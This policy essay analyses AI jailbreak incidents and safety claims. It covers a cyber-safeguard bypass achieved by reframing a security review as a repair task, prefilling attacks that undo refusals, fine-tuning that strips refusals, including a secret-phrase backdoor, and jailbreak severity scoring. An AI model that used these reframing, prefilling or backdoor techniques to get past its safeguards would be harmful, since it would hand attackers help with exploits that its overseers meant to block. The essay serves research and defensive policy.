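Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. Mowshowitz quotes her account in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

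Anthropic describes the same work in slightly more alarming terms. It says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. A script may test a repair by attempting the exploit, so Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same output. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code eighteen days later.

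Anthropic then tried to get the same results from other models. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If these results are right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models couldn't already provide.

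This is good evidence, but Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms it raised. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that lists it among fifty mistaken guesses, even though both "could" find it. A flaw in a short piece of code is also easier to find if the tester already knows that one is there. But Amazon's researchers had included Opus in their experiment, and Mowshowitz concludes that Fable 5 gave no advantage over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

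### Which claims did the finding test?

The Amazon finding had no bearing on the claim about universal jailbreaks. The technique produced one kind of help, and no public account suggests that it also produced help with malware, ransomware or attacks on power grids.

The jailbreak did bear on the claim that Fable 5 gives the public no unique offensive capability, because the researchers got past a safeguard in the field where Mythos is exceptional. The report would have refuted that claim if it had included even one task that the jailbroken Fable 5 could complete and no other widely available model could. Anthropic's replication indicates that it included no such task.

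But we can't tell from easy flaws what the technique would do with hard ones. A better test would be to apply the technique to code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, and check whether Fable 5 finds it. Anthropic didn't describe such a test when it restored the model. Its evidence shows that the reported outputs were harmless, but supports the broader claim less directly.

A safeguard also clearly failed. Fable 5 refused a request to look for security problems, then did much of the same work when the researchers described it differently. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic needed to block the work at all.

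### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's public explanation for the export controls. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, he said that researchers had found a jailbreak, that Anthropic had refused to fix it, and that the controls were meant to make the company fix it. He urged Anthropic to cooperate so that the government could lift the controls quickly. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, backed the decision.

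A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident". In this view, the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. An administration official added that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

These remarks suggest a better argument than one based on the outputs alone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using its most dangerous abilities. A way around them is therefore more worrying than it would be in a less dangerous model, even if the first outputs obtained are minor. On Friday afternoon, officials had known about the bypass for less than a day and could not tell what else it might expose.

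That argument is a better reason for a short pause than for a ban on all foreign nationals. It also implies that a closer look might turn up something worse, but by Anthropic's account two weeks of joint review found nothing worse. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, the controls ended after Anthropic built a fix, as Sacks had said they would.

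Most outside commentators thought the government had overreacted. The policy writer Dean W. Ball called the directive "cartoonish". Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask every day. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, she argued that nobody could remove this capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. More requests were blocked after the new classifier was introduced, which supports her argument to some extent.

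Mowshowitz went further than Anthropic and wrote that there had been no jailbreak. He still thought that Anthropic should have taken the model down, and that a government claiming an emergency deserves some deference before anyone examines its evidence. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine judged the jailbreak minor at most but admitted that it knew very little about the details.

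These opinions are less independent than one might expect from their number. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and most other critics relied on her description or Anthropic's. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison's blog, but the company chose her. The administration could have answered its critics by letting an expert it chose publish a technical assessment.

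### The safety margin

Anthropic published the categories behind its cyber classifiers in July. It prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as developing exploits. Fable 5's classifiers should block this work too, until Anthropic can better identify users it can trust. "Low-risk dual use" is usually defensive and includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and repairing simple or known flaws.

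Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, including a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, and calls this extra band the safety margin. If a classifier misjudges a request near the edge, the request that slips through is likely to be harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says Amazon's researchers got into this margin but not beyond it.

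Anthropic had said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. That earlier statement gives the explanation some support, which matters because a company could easily invent such an explanation after an attack. Outsiders can also test it, because if it is correct, the same technique should fail on requests from the prohibited category.

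The exploit demonstration is harder to fit into the margin. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet it described everything the technique produced as routine defensive work. The replication shows that this demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But an output can be an exploit even if it isn't useful to attackers, and a classifier that lets an easy exploit through might also let a difficult one through.

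The line between high and low risk also depends on other companies' products. Finding a flaw is high-risk unless other widely available models can easily find it too. A classifier can't determine this from the conversation, and the answer may change whenever a competitor releases a better model. A wide margin is a sensible response to this uncertainty, though it also blocks requests from defenders.

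### Two scales for severity

Security teams already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic was developing such a measure for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft in July.

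The draft has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors first score capability gain, meaning how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what already available tools allow. If that score is zero, they stop, and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, they also score how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can learn of it. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower.

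Kumari reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. The framework scores four factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical. The last column of the table is an estimate based on public accounts of the Amazon finding, not an official score.

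| Factor | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0, if Anthropic's replication is right |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
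| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer the model | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort | Fairly low: a simple request, then several manual steps |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | High once the press had described it |

Under Anthropic's draft, the scoring would stop after the first row, and the Amazon finding would be CJS-0. In the Forum's version, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a high score for ease of discovery would not make the finding serious. That is reasonable, because it doesn't matter how many people can learn a technique that gives them nothing new. But the whole result then depends on one comparison with other models, which Anthropic made in this case.

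The Forum says that findings scored zero still need attention under a platform's ordinary policies and security ratings, and Anthropic fixed the Amazon technique. On either scale, however, the finding could hardly have justified withdrawing the product.

Anthropic's example shows how the same output can get different scores at different times. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time and assumes that no other tool could. The capability gain is then high, so the scoring continues. If the technique found only this flaw, it would get zero for breadth, but assessors could still raise the final level because the output was a critical flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner can already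 detect it, and the finding is CJS-0.

### A baseline that moves

The score for Log4Shell falls because defenders now know about the flaw and can repair it, which makes the world safer. But a score can also fall because more attackers have acquired the same ability. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model lets a novice write a working exploit, and no other model lets a novice do this. A year later, three competitors release models that do. The jailbreak's capability gain has dropped to zero, although the public is in more danger than before. A software flaw's CVSS base score, by contrast, doesn't fall when other programs have similar flaws.

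Weak safeguards at one company could also lower every other company's score. If an attacker can easily jailbreak a competitor's model, that model arguably belongs among the tools already available. Each developer could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because attackers can jailbreak the others too. A government deciding whether to withdraw one product needs to know how much that product adds to what attackers can already do, so capability gain is the right measure. To find out whether the industry as a whole is making attacks easier, the government would need a second score measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year.

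### Who does the scoring?

Techzine objects that Anthropic is trying to set the rules for its whole industry. The Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic helped to found the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the framework. In an AI Frontiers article he co-wrote, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, finds that developers currently listen to reports but contest their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

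Anthropic's draft limits a developer's freedom by barring anyone from lowering the provisional level. But this rule covers only findings that get past the first question, which concerns capability gain. A developer can end the assessment there by judging the gain to be zero, so that score most needs an outside check. The developer could publish which models it compared, how many times it ran them and how often they succeeded, without revealing the technique.

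Anthropic has also changed its position on whether severity belongs in the definition of a jailbreak. When Pliny the Liberator announced his jailbreak in June, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. By that definition, Amazon's researchers had not found a jailbreak either. By the end of the month, Anthropic was calling such findings minor jailbreaks. The later usage is better because it lets people agree that somebody got past a safeguard even if they disagree about how much it mattered.

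### Can small jailbreaks add up?

A cyberattack usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit, moving through the network and hiding traces. If a different narrow jailbreak unlocks each step, an attacker could complete the attack without a universal one. Each jailbreak might rank as low if scored separately. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when it combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially worse risk.

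Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether assessors may raise a finding when every step has a capability gain of zero and the scoring has stopped there. The attacker could then get each piece of help from weaker models, and could presumably combine the pieces as well. But a strong model might carry results from one step to the next more reliably, which would give the attacker something new even though no single answer did. Assessors should be able to raise the finding, at least when someone shows that a chain of such jailbreaks completes an attack that weaker models can't.

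The number of narrow jailbreaks is informative too. If testers find a new one every week, a developer can fix them all and still have a classifier that people regularly get past. A severity scale grades individual findings, so the developer would have to separately report how often they turn up.

### What counts as universal?

Anthropic's most specific claim, that testers had found no universal jailbreak, relied on its own strict definition, under which a universal jailbreak must make the model respond as if it had no safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, instead describes a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently produces accurate, harmful information throughout a process that takes many exchanges with the model, so one toxic remark doesn't count.

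FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each area has 72 requests. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 put together by one experienced attacker.

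| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The differences between the models are too large to be an accident. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, and none were on Fable 5. According to Timm and colleagues, xAI and Google could have stopped these attacks with defences their competitors already use. The dollar figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, not of copying one.

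The zeros are less conclusive. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that rate would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. FAR.AI warns that its leaderboard is not a certificate of safety.

The scoring method also makes the threshold stricter. Automated judges classified each answer as harmful or not, and Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgments on 600 answers. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests before the judges scored it above 75%. The errors are probably not that even, but the test is still much more likely to miss a universal jailbreak than to report one that doesn't exist.

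Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They sent each attack as one message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and did not give the models tools or long tasks. Adaptive attacks take more resources, but the researchers note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where FAR.AI found nothing.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same models differently and got a different result. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the institute found one that bypassed all of the model's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, describes the results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing and developed some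 of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the specific attacks before the release.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after those fixes. Its figures also describe a different attacker, someone who works through a list of prepared attacks, while the institute's describe specialists who had several rounds to break the safeguards. A developer can truthfully cite FAR.AI's result as evidence that the model resists the first kind of attacker, but citing it as evidence that the model resists the specialists would be misleading, because they kept succeeding after OpenAI had seen their earlier attacks.

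The effort that developers report is hard to compare with either result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, while Anthropic's figure of 1,000 hours was for human testers. If an expert can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, neither total measures how long the safeguards will last. It would be more useful to know whether each new group of testers took longer to find a jailbreak after developers fixed the earlier ones.

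OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 Sol could hold even if a universal jailbreak exists. OpenAI says severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that it has placed barriers throughout the chain, so an attacker who completes one step should still fail at a later one. A jailbreak that works throughout a long hacking task tests this claim much more severely than Amazon's finding tested Anthropic's. OpenAI also relies on the model's limited ability. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. That limit would hold even if every safeguard failed, but it protects only well-defended targets, and Callahan criticises OpenAI for releasing the model anyway in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*.

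## Do prefilling and fine-tuning count when the developer offers them?

Amazon's researchers needed only typed prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Some services give customers more control by letting them write the start of the model's answer or train a copy of the model on their own examples. Both features have ordinary uses but can also weaken refusals. Customers have this privileged access only because the developer sold it to them, yet the developer may want to cite it as a reason to exclude the resulting harmful outputs from its safety claim.

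### How a few supplied words undo a refusal

A language model continues a text in the same way whether the model or a customer wrote the beginning. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks on generative models, trace a whole class of attacks to this tendency to complete a passage. Prefilling takes advantage of it by putting a compliant opening where the refusal would normally stand. If every harmful answer begins with such an opening, then

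P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose safety training has reduced the first factor to one in a million but left the second at 60%. Someone who tests the model with typed requests will almost never see a harmful answer. A customer who supplies the opening sets the first factor to 1, and the model then gives harmful answers 60% of the time.

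Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found something close to this in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared each safety-trained model with its base model, which had no safety training. At every token of the harmful answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

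D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the predictions are identical. The result was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had changed little about how the model would continue a harmful answer once it had started.

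The researchers also tried the reverse, starting the base models' answers with a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to 2.1% when its answer began with an apology and the words "I cannot". A model can therefore look safe in ordinary tests after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

Prefilling exposed this weakness. Llama 2 7B Chat hardly ever answered the harmful requests when the researchers simply asked. When they started its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content for 42.1% of the requests, and with 40 tokens it did so for 57.0%.

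Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train refusals. People who write example answers have no reason to begin helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise. The researchers therefore constructed 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal, and trained Llama 2 on them together with ordinary requests. The success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of the 40-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

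These models are old, so we can't tell from the figures how today's commercial models would do. But the figures help establish what developers could have known. By June 2024, Qi and colleagues had pointed out that customers could exploit Anthropic's prefilling feature in the same way, and had published a partial remedy that needed few resources.

### Newer models and where to put the check

Later work suggests that standard training still leaves this weakness, though better training can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a staged version of the same method. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. Models trained in stages also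 resisted prefilling better.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the activations of open models to find out why prefilling works. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, prefilling cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe that read the activations at the end of each request still gave the harmful requests that the model now answered an average harm score of about 0.98, compared with 0.06 for harmless requests. Larger models resisted somewhat better, with refusals falling from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion.

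Kwon acknowledges that part of this result is true by construction, because the model processes the request before the prefilled words and those words can't change earlier activations. In a more informative experiment, Kwon stopped the model from using the prefilled words when it wrote the next part of its answer. This cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25% in a base model with no safety training. Kwon concludes that prefilling works mainly through ordinary continuation rather than by switching off a special safety mechanism.

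This affects where a developer should put a classifier. A check on the request gives the same result whatever opening the customer supplies, and many input classifiers already work this way. But a jailbreak that rewrites the request also changes the check's input, and Kwon's probe gave harmful requests in unfamiliar wording an average score of only 0.49. A check on the request alone would also miss anything harmful in the opening, so the check should cover both the request and the opening.

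A developer can also check the answer while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens the model's turn is inserted partway through an answer, the activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the activations at the answer's own words. The difference grows as the answer gets longer. A service could pause at intervals to run this check, which might catch harmful text however it began. If the checks on both the request and the answer worked well enough, the developer could honestly include prefilling in its safety claim for the product, even if the model alone would fail.

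### Anthropic withdraws prefilling

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to its customers. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role play. Customers who prefilled a harmful answer may have had a forbidden purpose, but Anthropic could hardly have said that it didn't intend them to have access to prefilling.

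The policy changed in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which does not support prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Prefilled requests can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to its entry in the same notes. Neither entry gives a reason.

Safety is a plausible motive for removing prefilling, but there are others. A week before Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic fully launched a feature that guarantees the format of an answer, and controlling format had been one of the main uses of prefilling. Prefilling also worked poorly with models that reason before they answer, and Anthropic had already disallowed it in its extended reasoning mode in 2025.

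Anthropic has since removed other kinds of control. Its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that customers can no longer turn off the model's reasoning or force it to respond with a tool call, which was another way to control how a response began. Anthropic also now checks whether a customer has edited the conversation before a stored piece of reasoning. It links this check to distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. That reason concerns stored reasoning, so it doesn't explain why prefilling ended.

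Customers can still prefill at the hosting companies that *Sockpuppetting* identified. Anthropic's earlier models also accepted prefilling, and the company kept selling some of them after February. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of these models, for retirement on 30 November 2026.

### What does the withdrawal concede?

Removing prefilling doesn't prove that an earlier safety claim was false, because that depends on whether the claim covered prefilling and how often prefilled attacks worked. But Anthropic does connect access with misuse in a footnote to the system card for Opus 4.6. In its automated tests, a testing model can still prefill part of an answer, because this sometimes draws out useful information. Anthropic tells the model that scores these tests not to count the resulting behaviour on many measures, since it "does not reflect an opportunity for real-world misuse" when customers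 can't prefill.

That is reasonable for Opus 4.6 as a hosted product. By the same reasoning, similar behaviour in the earlier models reflected an opportunity for misuse while Anthropic sold prefilling with them. If Anthropic claimed that its whole API was safe, prefilled attacks on those models count against the claim, even though Anthropic later withdrew prefilling.

The footnote also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 showed similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour in these tests. If the scoring model excused some behaviour in Opus 4.6 that it counted against Opus 4.5, the comparison makes the newer model look slightly better than it is, although it may still be a fair comparison of the two products. Anthropic reduced the problem by having its testing model rely less on this kind of prefilling for all models.

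Ending prefilling restricts access without making the model more robust. The weakness could be exploited again if Anthropic brought the feature back or someone stole the weights. The restriction also applies only to unfinished answers. Anthropic still measures how the model behaves after a tester has invented whole earlier turns in the model's voice, and it counts bad behaviour in that test.

### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

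Fine-tuning services raise a harder question because they change the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's service only let them upload examples and choose how many times to train on them.

The researchers used three kinds of data. The openly harmful sets contained 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Another set had 10 examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to see itself as completely obedient. The third kind was harmless data from public collections of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which a customer might use to make a model more helpful. The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful requests based on uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness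 from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5. The starting rates differ because the researchers used different system prompts.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
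| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks did not stop it. A customer who uploads such examples is plainly misusing the service, so the developer can at least say that the customer broke the rules.

The developer can't say that about the harmless data. A company that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca would have followed the rules and wanted no harmful answers, yet its copy would have given harmful answers to almost a third of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues imagine a tutoring service for schoolchildren built on such a copy. A pupil with only a text box could ask it for something dangerous and might get an answer without a jailbreak. The developer could not discount that answer by citing privileged access, because the pupil had none, or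 by accusing the tutoring company of misuse.

Not every model loses its refusals in this way. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on summaries of conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on arithmetic problems had little effect on either model. The damage depends on the model and the data, so a provider can measure it before offering a model for fine-tuning.

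The 2024 study also connects this problem with prefilling. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where most of the safety training had taken effect. Six small updates to the weights raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The 2023 experiments did not measure how much damage the answers could do in practice. Qi and colleagues also told OpenAI about the results before publication and thought the company might add protections in response. The figures therefore can't show whether a current service is safe. A provider that considers them outdated could repeat the test on its present models, with both harmful and ordinary data, and publish the rates before and after training.

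### What a provider can check

OpenAI was already screening uploaded data in 2023, but its fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 recognised all of them when the researchers used it as a filter. But none of the filters they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the examples of obedience. No filter could reasonably reject Alpaca either, because there is nothing wrong with the examples in it.

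A provider can also add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time after training, instead of 91.8%. When they fine-tuned it on the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusal examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. In both cases, the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

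Restricting the training worked better. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. This cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% after training on harmful examples, and from 23.4% to 3.2% after training on the conversation summaries. The model learned to summarise almost as well as it did without the limit, but its accuracy on arithmetic was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The attacks came from the earlier study, so they were not designed to defeat this defence. The defence also requires control over the training, which a provider has on its own service but loses when other people hold the weights.

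Finally, a provider can test the copy before releasing it to the customer. This catches accidental damage but is easier for an attacker to evade. In the 2023 study, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The resulting copy gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in an ordinary test and 63.3% when they included the phrase.

For that reason, a provider should also keep its classifiers running while people use the copy. The customer's training doesn't change the weights of a separate classifier. But a probe that reads the copy's internal activations might need retesting, since fine-tuning can change those activations.

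### Who answers for the customised model?

One position is that a developer is responsible for the model's safety under every kind of access it sells, because only the developer can add or remove these features and it earns money from them. This argument is very strong for prefilling, since the customer is using a documented feature and has not changed the model. For fine-tuning, it would mean that the developer's safety claim had to cover every set of examples that anyone might upload. The 2023 results would have refuted such a claim for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

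The opposite position is that a customer who fine-tunes a model has made a different one. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the customer alone decides what goes into the training data. Qi and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that fine-tuning may break the causal link between the original developer and a later harm, and that the tutoring company should invest as much in safety as if it had built the model.

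But on a hosted service, the developer's own software makes the new model on the developer's machines, and the customer can't inspect the result. A developer who calls the altered copy a different model must also accept that the original's test results are not evidence about the copy, and should tell customers so before they pay. The developer can't consistently advertise the original's safety to people who want to fine-tune it and then say their copies are somebody else's product.

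A third position is that the safety claim should cover the service together with its checks. The developer would claim that ordinary fine-tuning by customers leaves the rate of harmful answers below a stated limit, and that someone with bad intentions would need more than a stated amount of effort to get past the screening and the classifiers. It would not promise that the weights stay safe whatever customers do to them.

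| Position | What the developer asserts | Prefilled answer | Copy trained on harmful data | Copy trained on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer answers for all the access it sells | No feature of the service raises the rate of harmful answers above the limit | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The customer has made a different model | The unaltered model stays below the limit | Counts, since the weights are the same | Does not count | Does not count |
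| The claim covers the service with its checks | Ordinary use and training stay below the limit, and defeating the checks takes a stated effort | Counts if it gets past the checks within that effort | Counts if it gets past the checks within that effort | Counts |

The third position is the most reasonable for a hosted service. It holds the developer responsible for the safeguards it controls, and it distinguishes a customer who uploads summaries from one who uploads weapon instructions. Outsiders can also test a claim made on these terms by uploading both kinds of data and recording what gets through. But the developer chooses the limits, and could set the stated effort so low that the claim offers little protection.

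Responsibility for customers can also be divided. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let a company reselling its models identify its end customers, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban one of them without cutting off the whole company. The profiles cover API access in general, but a fine-tuning provider could use the same approach to suspend someone who attacks a customised copy without interrupting lessons for the tutoring company's other pupils.

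## Does the claim cover a model whose weights have been changed?

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it on their own machines, where the developer cannot inspect the training data, run its classifiers or close an account. A developer may therefore argue that a harmful answer from an altered copy is not evidence about the model it released. Software companies have long used a similar argument to reject reports of attacks that work only if the attacker already controls the computer.

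### The administrator comparison

In the Microsoft blog post *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) describes a report that an attacker could turn off two Windows security features by changing certain settings. The report was correct, but only an administrator, who has full control of the machine, can change those settings. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. The settings exist to let administrators decide the security policy, so an administrator who changes them has not broken into anything.

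In an earlier post with the same main title, Chen (2010) discusses a programming error in a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Only an administrator could trigger the error. Chen agrees that it needs fixing but says it is not a security bug, because an administrator has much simpler ways to take over the machine.

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* turns this reasoning into a rule. A security boundary separates the code and data of parts of a system that have different levels of trust. By default, Microsoft issues a security update only if a flaw defeats the purpose of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough. The separation between an ordinary program and the kernel is a boundary, but the one between an administrator and the main Windows kernel isn't, because administrators are already trusted and can disable security features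 and uninstall updates. Microsoft added this exclusion to the published criteria in January 2019, so researchers can check it before they report an attack.

Someone who holds a model's weights is like the administrator, and training away the model's refusals is like turning off a security feature. If a developer claims only that people who type prompts into its product won't get weapon instructions, an altered copy that gives those instructions does not refute the claim. Like Microsoft, the developer can state this limit in advance, and an outsider doesn't need to see the model's output to check whether somebody changed the weights.

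### Where the comparison fails

Microsoft's security criteria cover some attacks by administrators. A category added in May 2026 includes a feature that protects cryptographic keys, with the stated goal that even an administrator can't export a protected key in readable form. Microsoft intends to fix flaws that defeat this goal. A company can therefore make a security claim about highly privileged attackers if it has built something that resists them. Developers usually leave modified weights out of their claims because they have no such protection, and they should give that as the reason.

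According to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*, researchers at the security company SafeBreach argued that the administrator rule is too narrow, because malicious software can run with an administrator's rights. An attacker could then use the owner's powers against the owner by replacing parts of the kernel with older versions, which would bring back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed.

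Somebody who removes an AI model's refusals may want help with attacking strangers who have never used the model, whereas an administrator who weakens a computer mainly endangers that computer and those who depend on it. The holder of the weights also gains a model that helps with requests it used to refuse, while Chen's administrator already had full control and gained nothing from the extra step.

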